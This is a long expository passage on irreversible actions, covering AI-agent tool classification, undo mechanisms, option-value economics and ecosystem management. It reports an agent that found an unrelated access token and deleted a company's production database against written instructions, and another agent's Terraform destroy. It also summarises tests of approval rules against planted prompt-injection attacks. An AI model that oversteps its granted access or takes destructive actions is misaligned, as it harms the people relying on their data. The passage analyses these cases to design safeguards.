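Another study, *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), trained one filter for several two-armed robots. The filter reduced collisions from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on robots used in training and to 49.8% on unfamiliar robots, though collisions became slightly more common on one unfamiliar robot. It therefore reduces risk but is far from keeping the robot in the safe set. Both studies took place in simulation, and neither filter guarantees safety.

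In the first of these studies, a person can choose the instruction, but the researchers still had to define failure for training, which they did by hand as a distance to each forbidden object. Distance would not work for rules about spilling a drink or leaving a heavy object on a fragile one, so they asked eleven models that handle both images and text to pick out the failures in 500 scenes, half of which showed one. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures, and GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%. RoboBrain 2.0 caught 85.6% but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless scenes. A value function trained on labels that missed more than four failures in ten would rate many of the states leading to those failures as safe, no matter how many steps ahead it looked.

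## Sorting an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone

A company that lets an agent use its email, files and databases has a list of the tools the agent can call, and can work out in advance which calls it could undo. The agent can then act alone when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and ask a person when it wouldn't. This doesn't require a simulator like the one in which ReGuard learned to look ahead, which the company usually doesn't have.

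### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's calls into five classes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Yes |
| R1, restorable | Writing the saved earlier state back | Editing a private file after copying it | Yes, but it must tell the user |
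| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking that can be cancelled for a fixed fee | Only within a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Only with approval each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Sending private data to an outsider | No |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if that state is on record in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log that lists every old value does not help an agent that lacks permission to restore those values. Deleting a message from a public page does not fully undo the post if someone has already read it.

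Whether an action can be reversed or compensated for does not determine whether it is harmful. If an agent charges a thousand customers twice, some of them may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep separate rules for severity and permission.

Each tool gets the class of its worst effect, and a tool nobody has classified counts as R4. Narrow rules can lower the class of particular calls, such as a file edit in preview mode. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, does not automatically qualify for a lower class, because it may call a function that writes data. A company can also lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but the original class applies if the system cannot confirm the saved copy before the call.

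Classifying calls one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Neither reading a customer's record nor fetching a web page changes anything, but an agent that has read the record can leak it in the address of the page it requests. Multi-step guardrails address this problem by looking ahead, while the classifier's "session guard" looks back at earlier calls. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

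### How good are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. About 62% of the tools are R0 and 21% are R4. Only 31 are R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking first or drawing on a budget.

These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and reached a rating for 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review covered all 31 tools labelled restorable and moved 30 of them to a higher class. Some of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The review was not independent, but its results are a reason to distrust an R1 label that nobody has tested.

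Waghmare and Sufi then applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 949 of the runs, the test designers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
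|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, with only nine more requests. All 11 depended on treating a web request as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reads, the score fell back to 18. The gain therefore came from tracking where data might go, and grading more finely how easily an action can be undone added nothing.

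Neither rule saves people much work. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The replay also doesn't show what happens after a request, since nobody approved or refused anything. A reviewer who sees more than one request per task may start approving them without reading, which would make the result of 29 out of 29 much less meaningful.

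### When undo erases somebody else's work

Some of the strongest evidence in the same paper comes from running undo procedures and checking what they restored. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its original state, which also erased the colleague's work. Merging the two histories instead removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

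The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and the undo procedure dropped the table. The database looked as it had at the start, but the new row was gone. Dropping a table with automatic numbering also left an empty internal table behind. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class table creation as compensable instead of restorable, although the leftover table is harmless. The database's own ROLLBACK command could not undo an update, because the tool had made the change permanent before it returned.

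Git, a program that keeps versions of code, had two similar problems. Undoing a commit, a saved version, normally worked, but undoing one that completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files without the record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made another commit since the agent's, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. A simple check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

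The same tool can belong in different classes on different computers. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The researchers chose all these cases to test particular claims and used only a few test files for each, so the results show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Transactions, compensation and POLAR

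Within one database, a transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all, so a failure halfway leaves nothing to clean up. An agent that books a trip on three companies' websites has no such protection. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) proposed pairing each step of a long database job with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

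The order of an agent's steps matters a good deal when some of them cannot be undone. Suppose a hotel booking is free to cancel, a train ticket costs 20 to cancel, and a nonrefundable flight costs 300. Each has a 10% chance of being sold out, and the trip is useless without all three. An agent that books the flight first, then the train, then the hotel loses about 53 on average. If it books in the opposite order, it loses less than 2 on average, because it doesn't buy the flight until the other two bookings have succeeded.

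Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the compensating steps before the agent acts. A person who knows the tools writes down what can reverse each one, under what conditions and with what loss. Before each change, the program searches these rules for a way back from the proposed action and gives every step $u$ of that path $\pi$ a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1. The path is only as good as its weakest step:

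$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

An exact reversal can score 1 and a cancellation with a fairly large loss can score 0.81, so a path that includes both gets 0.81. POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no path.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom service tasks. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two stronger ones scored lower than before. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers can legitimately request, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

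The search for a recovery path may not have caused the airline gains either. In another test, the researchers removed every rule except those for exact reversals. The airline rules included no exact reversals, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when it changes less. Kang and colleagues did not run the recovery paths to see whether they worked, and their task scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

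### What the agent believes and what it has changed

Software can rewind an agent's memory at any time, but a recovery path has to work on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's beliefs from the state of the world. The beliefs are the text the agent is working from, and deleting the latest part always returns them to an earlier state. The world state includes the emails the agent has sent and the payments it has made. If software rewinds only the beliefs of an agent that has paid a bill, the agent no longer knows it has paid and may pay again.

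Zhai and colleagues use four classes of action, which roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. Their method handles cases where the user changes their mind while an agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for what it can from that point on, and makes a new plan. In simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for restarting, a difference small enough to be chance. The method discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for a restart. Every tool was simulated and correctly labelled.

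POLAR determines whether an action is allowed, while the method in *Revisable by Design* repairs the consequences of actions already taken. Both depend on someone classifying the tools correctly. Zhai and colleagues prove that compensation has an unavoidable cost and that a conflicting irreversible action cannot be repaired, but these results follow directly from how they define the classes.

Undoing an agent's actions can also fail if the agent keeps no lessons from them, because it may make the same mistake again. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore both the environment and the agent's working text, but keep a separate record of what went wrong. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points in their tests. The method only works in environments that the system can return to a saved state, which excludes most of the outside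 world.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These figures are rough because a language model made the judgements.

### Penalising lost options

An agent could learn to avoid irreversible changes without anyone labelling its tools. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce the agent's reward when it makes states unreachable. Let $R(x;s)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, and 0 otherwise. If the agent is in $x$ and $b$ is a baseline state for comparison, the simplest version of the penalty is

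$$d(x;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\{R(b;s) - R(x;s),\ 0\},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Suppose a database has three tables with no backups, and the agent can delete tables but not recreate them. Each table is either present or gone, which gives eight states, all reachable at the start. Deleting one table leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Deleting a second adds 0.25, and a third adds 0.125. If the agent can restore the tables from a backup, all eight states stay reachable and the penalty is zero.

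The penalty is 0.5 whether the first table holds scratch data or every customer's orders, because the formula gives all states the same weight. That includes bad states, so the formula also penalizes the agent for destroying the last copy of a stolen password list, even though doing so prevents the list's misuse. Heim and colleagues' safety measure avoids this problem by counting only safe actions, but somebody then has to define failure.

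The choice of baseline can also give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is its starting state, the agent is penalized for lost options no matter who removes them, so it has a reason to stop a colleague from deleting an obsolete table. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for saving a table from a faulty clean-up job. If the penalty also counts how many steps away each state is, the agent can then reduce the penalty by deleting the table, because the table would have been deleted had it done nothing.

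The "stepwise" version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both incentives. It can miss delayed damage, such as a deletion scheduled for the weekend, unless the program simulates what would follow from the action and from doing nothing.

### Two deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes losing the database behind an online course platform on 26 February 2026. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied the old file across. The agent loaded that file and ran Terraform's "destroy" command,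 which removed the real platform and its automatic backups. Fortune (2026) also traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on his new laptop.

Grigorev could see no surviving backup and began planning for a permanent loss. Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), his cloud provider, then found a copy he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Waghmare and Sufi would class the deletion as hard to recover from but not irreversible, because a copy existed but only someone else could restore it. Neither Grigorev nor the agent could have known beforehand that AWS would have a copy.

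On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the Cursor coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a password or key. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds. Written instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing in Railway's interface enforced them.

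The volume also held its own backups. Even a backup that restores perfectly in every test is lost if it shares a volume with the original and somebody deletes that volume. Crane's company restored a three-month-old copy and tried to rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, a laborious form of compensation.

Railway later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware reported that the data came back "apparently in full", and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all of it. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that the call had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

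According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the same interface now take effect only after 48 hours. A delay helps only if the restore works. In the forum post *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user reports that they reattached a deleted volume within the grace period but still couldn't access the data.

Crane cites an earlier deletion, from December 2025, in which a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had told it not to run anything. Recovery does not always succeed. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a short Russian news report, Antipov (2026) describes an agent that mistook a production database for a test one, and says that backups saved only part of the data.

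### Tidying a production database

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test accounts from a database with 2 million customers. The agent's first plan has four calls:

| Proposed call | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count the test accounts | R0 | The agent uses a login that cannot write |
| Delete them | R4, or R1 with a confirmed backup | The deletion takes effect at once |
| Email the account holders | R4 | Nobody can recall the message |
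| Delete old backups to free space | R4 | This removes the means of undoing other mistakes |

The task needs neither of the last two calls, so the agent drops them. The count is 4,100, but the developers remember creating 4,000 accounts. The other 100 belong to real customers at a firm called Testa, whose addresses contain "test". The agent has found this mistake without changing anything, and the agent narrows the search.

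The agent then copies the 4,000 accounts, with any linked orders and invoices, to storage where its login can add files but not delete them. It also checks what else a deletion triggers. If removing an account cancels a subscription at a payment company or sends a farewell email, restoring the saved rows would not reverse those effects, so the deletion remains R4.

The company tests the restore before the agent deletes anything. It loads the copy into an empty database, compares the contents with the originals, and checks that its software can read them. Grigorev now runs a similar test every night. It builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and then runs a simple query on it. A query that only counts rows would miss damaged contents, so a fuller comparison is worthwhile before a large deletion.

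Under a strict reading of the classes, the agent could now go ahead and report afterwards. A careful company would still require it to get approval the first time, because the harm would be large if the label were wrong. The request should include the database name, the list of accounts, the backup location and the restore test result. As with asking a mentor, approval helps only if the person giving it can recognise a bad plan.

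The agent deletes the accounts in a single transaction, which cancels itself unless it deletes exactly 4,000. Once the transaction is final, only the backup can reverse it. Ten days later, the sales team finds that it needed 30 of the accounts for a demonstration. Restoring the whole database would erase ten days of customer orders, so the agent restores only those 30 accounts and their linked records, skipping any whose ID somebody has since reused.

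Railway's 48-hour window would have closed eight days earlier. A backup has to last longer than a mistake can go unnoticed, so if some accounts are used only for a quarterly report, the company should keep the copy for at least a quarter. But if a customer has asked the company to erase their data for good, a backup would defeat the purpose, so the checks have to come before the deletion.

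## Taking an irreversible decision while still learning what is at stake

The company that tidied its database knew that losing real customers' records would do harm, but a landowner considering clearing a forest may not know whether the loss would matter. The forest may hold a plant that leads to a valuable medicine, or nothing of value. The $p(1-r)$ comparison of prevention with recovery takes the risks as given, so it can't settle whether to act on today's estimates or wait for better ones. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, if information will arrive while the decision-maker can still use it.

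### Land that may be worth 22 or nothing

Suppose that developing a piece of land pays its owner 6 now and 10 later. Leaving it wild pays 2 now. Later, the wild land will be worth either 22 or 0, with equal chances, and the owner can still develop it then and receive the same 10. Developed land can never become wild again.

Developing now yields 6 + 10 = 16. If the owner waits and learns nothing, the wild land is worth 11 on average in the later period, slightly more than the 10 from developing it then. Waiting yields 2 + 11 = 13, so the owner should develop now.

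If the owner will learn the truth before the second decision, they can keep the land wild when it is worth 22 and develop it when it is worth nothing. On average, waiting then yields

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 22 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 18,$$

which beats 16. The payoffs and the odds are the same as before, but the right decision has flipped. The option value is 18 − 13 = 5. All of it comes from the half of cases in which the wild land turns out to be worthless and the owner can still collect 10.

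Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general argument. If $W$ is the later value of the wild land and $D$ the later value of developing it, the option value is

$$OV = \mathbb{E}[\max(W, D)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[W], \mathbb{E}[D]).$$

The option value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the values is at least as good as choosing before. It raises the first-period payoff needed to justify developing now from more than 3 without learning to more than 8 with it. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes the option value as a subsidy. If a planner ignores the prospect of learning, a payment of 5 for leaving the land wild exactly corrects the mistake.

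The argument compares only averages, so it doesn't assume aversion to risk. Waiting is the riskier choice here, because it ends in a total of 24 or 12, while developing now gives a certain 16. An owner who cared only about the worst outcome would develop at once. Option value also grows with uncertainty. In the table, the average later value of the wild land is always 11.

| Later value of wild land, equal chances | Waiting, nothing learned | Waiting, truth learned | Option value | Best choice if the owner will learn |
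|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 | Develop now, for 16 |
| 16 or 6 | 13 | 15 | 2 | Develop now, for 16 |
| 22 or 0 | 13 | 18 | 5 | Wait |

The owner should pay at most 18 − 16 = 2 for the information, because without it they would develop and get 16. This is less than the option value of 5, which Fisher and Hanemann therefore call a conditional value of information, meaning the gain from learning given that the owner has not developed. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead applies the term to the smaller figure. It also warns against treating the value as a separate benefit of the land. An owner who has already compared 18 with 16 would count the same gain twice by adding 5 to the 18.

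### What has to be true for waiting to pay

If the owner has a chance $\ell$ of learning the truth before the second decision, waiting yields $13 + 5\ell$, so it beats developing now only if $\ell$ is above 60%. The information also has to be fairly accurate. If the owner commissions and follows a survey that gives the right answer with probability $a$, whichever answer is right, waiting yields $7 + 11a$, so the survey has to be right more than about 82% of the time for waiting to be better. "More research is needed" is therefore a weak reason to wait unless somebody can say what the owner is likely to learn from it, and by when.

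For information to have value, it must also be able to change the owner's decision. In the table's first row, wild land is worth at least as much as developed land whatever the owner discovers, so the discovery has no value. Information also has no value to someone who has no choices left. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) uses this to define a "critical period", in which failing to act means that acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever anyone learns. A critical period resembles a point of no return, but it depends on what people value as well as on what is physically possible. For example, if a lake's trout die out and nobody cares much, the extinction is irreversible but the period was not critical.

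Waiting must also leave the other option open. If the developer may withdraw the offer, and the chance that it still stands later is $s$, waiting yields $13 + 5s$. Waiting is then at least as good as deciding now only if $s$ is at least 60%.

The simple model also assumes that the owner learns just as much by leaving the land alone. Fisher and Krutilla think this is realistic for wild species, because people discover a plant's medical uses through research, not by clearing its habitat. If the owner can learn only by developing, the advice changes. Suppose the owner has to develop a tenth of the land to find out what the rest is worth, and all payoffs are proportional to area. In the first period, the developed tenth pays 0.6 and the rest pays 1.8, for a total of 2.4. In the second, the developed tenth pays 1 and the rest pays nine tenths of 16, or 14.4. The two periods together pay 17.8,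 compared with 16 from developing everything, even though the trial permanently uses up a tenth of the land.

A trial like this works only if its results arrive before the owner has to commit the rest. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the chlorofluorocarbons once used in refrigerators. The gases escaped mainly after people had scrapped the refrigerators, and the skin cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer would take even longer to appear. Nobody could limit such an experiment to a small part of the atmosphere, and by the time it produced a clear answer, many more refrigerators would contain gases that had yet to escape.

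Few researchers have measured option values in real decisions. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculated one for a partly hypothetical case based on a wild perennial relative of maize found in a remote part of Mexico. A perennial crop would spare farmers from replanting every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefit was $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development, but the option value was still $0.33 billion. Development should therefore wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

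The OECD chapter describes two studies with very different results. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents valued being able to learn more for a year before committing at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and its question hypothetical, so the Costa Rican result is probably the better guide to public decisions about land.

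### When prevention is irreversible too

In the land example, only development is permanent, but preventing harm often requires a permanent commitment too. Suppose a town discharges sewage into a lake and can build a treatment plant for 10. The pollution is equally likely to do damage worth 24 in total or none, and the town will know which after a year. If it expected to learn nothing, it should build at once, because 10 is less than the average damage of 12.

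If the town waits for the answer, it won't pay for a plant it doesn't need. But if the pollution is harmful, some of the damage will be permanent by then. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

| Share of the damage that a year's delay makes permanent | Wait a year, then decide | Build now, no resale | Build now, resell for 8 if not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 25% | 8 | 10 | 6 |
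| 50% | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 75% | 12 | 10 | 6 |

In the second row, if the plant has no resale value, the prospect of learning changes the best decision from building to waiting. If the town can sell an unneeded plant for 8, it should build now. In the last row, building after a year would still prevent a quarter of the damage, but that benefit is worth only 6 and the plant costs 10, so the first year is a critical period.

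The same conflict appears in climate policy, on a much larger scale. Greenhouse gases can stay in the air for centuries and may push the climate past a tipping point, but money spent on cutting emissions often cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the two effects together. The prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now, in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control now, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste.

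Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. Epstein (1980) derived general conditions under which better future information should make people more cautious today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet them. They then added uncertainty and learning to an existing climate model. For most of the values they tried, they found that a government expecting better information about damages should cut emissions less now than one expecting none. This is good evidence that expecting better information can favour waiting, but the underlying model dates from 1994, so the result is weak support for waiting today.

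Later results are more favourable to early action. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, conclude that the case for caution and Epstein's conditions both apply more widely than economists had recognised. The case for caution can still fail, for instance when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for more in another. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, because the two kinds of irreversibility favour opposite choices. When uncertainty is large enough, cutting emissions immediately is the better choice in their model.

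Polluting equipment can be a sunk cost too. A new coal power station commits its owner for decades, and it will lose much of its value if governments later decide to cut emissions quickly. *To build or not to build?*, a study of capital and climate policy, finds that a rising carbon tax reduces investment in polluting assets, and so lowers emissions in the short term. An analysis is therefore biased towards waiting if it counts a wind farm as a commitment but not the power station that somebody would build instead.

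Fisher and Krutilla also doubt that a wasted investment is comparable to a lost species. One firm's useless factory matters a great deal to its owner but usually little to society, which still knows how to build factories. They suggest that losing all knowledge of how to make a certain kind of machine would be closer to extinction. They also give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. A later Congress could reverse a decision to protect them and use the hot water to generate electricity, but no law could bring the geysers back once a power company had drained them. This is a good reason to give irreversible environmental loss more weight than wasted investment when judging most single projects. It is less convincing for climate policy, where the investment is large enough to affect the whole economy.

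### A factory that can wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to business. Suppose a factory costs 400, which its owner can't recover, and makes one item per period forever. The item sells for 100 now, and from the next period on it will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 25% per period.

If the owner builds now, the expected income is 100 now and 100 in every later period, with a present value of 500. The profit is 100, so under the usual rule the owner would build. An owner who waits one period can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory would then earn a profit of 350, and half of that, discounted by one period, is 140, so waiting is better by 40. Dixit and Pindyck compare this opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to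 buy a share at a fixed price. Investing now gives up that option, so its value is part of the cost of investing.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same quantity he and Arrow had identified. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two differ. Dixit and Pindyck's value has two parts, the value of new information and the value of postponement itself, which exists even without uncertainty.

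If the factory's owner waited a period but learned nothing, the expected profit of 100 would arrive one period later and be worth 80 today, so delay alone costs 20. Learning raises the value of waiting from 80 to 140, so Arrow and Fisher's option value is 60. Dixit and Pindyck's also subtracts the cost of delay, which leaves 40. For the land, Arrow and Fisher's option value is 5, and Dixit and Pindyck's is 2 because delay alone costs 3.

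Postponing an investment can also increase its value. Suppose the price were certain to stay at 100 but the factory's cost were about to fall from 400 to 300. Building next period would be worth 160 today, compared with 100 for building now. Dixit and Pindyck's theory counts this gain of 60, but Arrow and Fisher's does not, because the investor learns nothing by waiting.

*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann option values equivalent?* explains that Arrow and Fisher's option value assumes nobody invests in the first period. It can therefore be positive even when investing at once is the right choice. If developing the land paid 10 now instead of 6, the owner would get 20 from developing immediately and 18 from waiting. Arrow and Fisher's option value would still be 5, while Dixit and Pindyck's would be zero. A positive Arrow and Fisher value shows that waiting has a benefit,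 but the owner still has to subtract what waiting costs before deciding.

### The price of precaution

Governments have addressed irreversible harm in laws and treaties. The 1992 Rio Declaration adopts a version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the United States, federal agencies must discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a project involves, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitment. This timing agrees with the theory, because an assessment made afterwards can't affect the decision.

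Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "irreversible" is too broad to support a rule by itself. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. An afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered, and neither can five years in which an Alaskan oil field produced nothing.

He offers option value as one way to make the principle precise. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) had proposed that regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should take precautions now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". In the land example, the careful choice is to leave the land alone and learn, but a pollutant left alone can keep accumulating, so keeping the choice open requires action.

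The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precaution has its own risks. Fisher and Krutilla acknowledge that preserving a valley can lead to floods or power failures that a dam would have prevented. Suppose the development in the land example is such a dam, and a flood during the waiting period would cost 40. Waiting is better by only 2, so building now is better if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A rule against taking any irreversible step under uncertainty would not settle the choice, since a flood can also do permanent harm. Nor would it settle the choice for the town by the lake, because both building and waiting commit the town to something.

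Sunstein's version largely avoids this objection, because regulators can decline to keep an option open when they would have to give up too much to do so. The landowner gives up 3 by waiting and gains 5. If waiting meant giving up 6, developing now would be better by the same reasoning. But the calculation needs probabilities, and people often lack them when the stakes are highest. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting may still help in such cases by revealing the probabilities.

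For catastrophic risks, Sunstein proposes a separate principle, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst outcomes. It applies even if regulators never learn more about the risk. For example, a sea wall can be worth building even if nobody will ever predict the next great storm. But action and inaction can each have a terrible worst case, and regulators who consider only one of them will only confirm the answer they started with.

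Sunstein's second meaning of "irreversible" covers the loss of something, such as a species, that differs in kind from anything that could replace it. This meaning affects what counts as undoing the damage. Fisher and Krutilla compare a restored wilderness to a copy of a great painting, which may satisfy most museum visitors but not those who care whether it is the original. Similarly, a replanted forest may be a complete recovery for a hiker who wants shade and a view, but it is at best compensation for a biologist who wanted to study the species that lived only in the old one. Sunstein does not claim that irreplaceable things have infinite value, and this meaning of "irreversible" doesn't imply any particular amount of precaution.

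## Climate and managed ecosystems: where recovery is still possible

In the earlier examples of cars and aircraft, a failure ended the run. A pasture or a climate continues after conditions turn bad, and people may be able to restore good ones. But societies steer such systems slowly and imperfectly, and a policy that has to continue forever may lapse. So it matters both whether people can maintain a good state and how much continuing effort that takes.

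### Shelters, glades and lakes

In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) compare humanity to people in a boat on a river. Sunny and dark stretches of the river stand for good and bad conditions. The current stands for how the system changes by itself, and rowing stands for management. The table gives the main regions of the river.

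| Region | Conditions now | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Good | They stay good without management |
| Glade | Good | They turn bad without management, but people can reach a shelter without a bad spell |
| Lake | Good | People can keep them good by managing forever, or reach a shelter through a bad spell |
| Backwater | Good | People can keep them good by managing forever, but can't reach a shelter |
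| Abyss | Good or bad | Whatever people do, the system ends up in a trench |
| Trench | Bad | Nobody can make them good again |

The first four regions together make up the safe set. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) estimates the regions with the trimming algorithm and an extension of it. An abyss where conditions are still good is a dead end. In milder dead ends, a bad spell is unavoidable but good conditions can return afterwards.

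### Two plants on one piece of land

One of the 2016 paper's examples is a fictitious piece of land on which two kinds of plant compete. Each changes the soil in its own favour, and people harvest both. If the plants cover shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the land, and people harvest them at rates $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

$$\dot x_1 = x_1\left(\sqrt{x_1(1-x_2)} - x_1 - h_1\right)$$

$$\dot x_2 = x_2\left(2\left[\sqrt{x_2(1-x_1)} - x_2\right] - h_2\right)$$

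The factor of 2 makes the second plant more productive. Both harvest rates are normally 0.2, and conditions count as good when the plants together cover more than 65% of the land.

If only the first plant grows, its cover settles at 52%, where $\sqrt{x_1} - x_1 = 0.2$, so conditions are bad. If only the second grows, its cover settles at 79%, where $\sqrt{x_2} - x_2 = 0.1$. This second state is in a shelter because it stays good under normal harvesting.

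If the first plant dominates, managers can raise its cover to 79% as well by imposing a quota that halves both harvest rates. But this state is in a lake, and if the quota lapses, cover drops below 65% in about three of the model's time units.

The managers can instead ban harvesting of the second plant and harvest the first at a rate of 0.4. If the second plant starts on 5% of the land, total cover falls from 84% to about 45% before it recovers, and it stays below 65% for nearly seven units of time. The managers can then resume normal harvesting, and the second plant will spread to 79% of the land without further help.

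Heitzig and colleagues call this choice the lake dilemma. The quota avoids a bad spell now but depends on every future manager to maintain it, while the ban causes one bad spell and then needs no upkeep. Someone planning for the next few units of time should keep the quota, but someone planning for hundreds should probably choose the ban, unless the people who live off the land could not get through the bad spell. The paper's real-world example is a move to a carbon-free economy that temporarily lowers welfare in poorer countries. Kittel and colleagues add that in some lakes the choice has a deadline, because even constant management can't keep the system there indefinitely.

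The dilemma also depends on how much cover people consider enough. If the threshold were 45%, the first plant's 52% would count as good, and the land would already be in a shelter.

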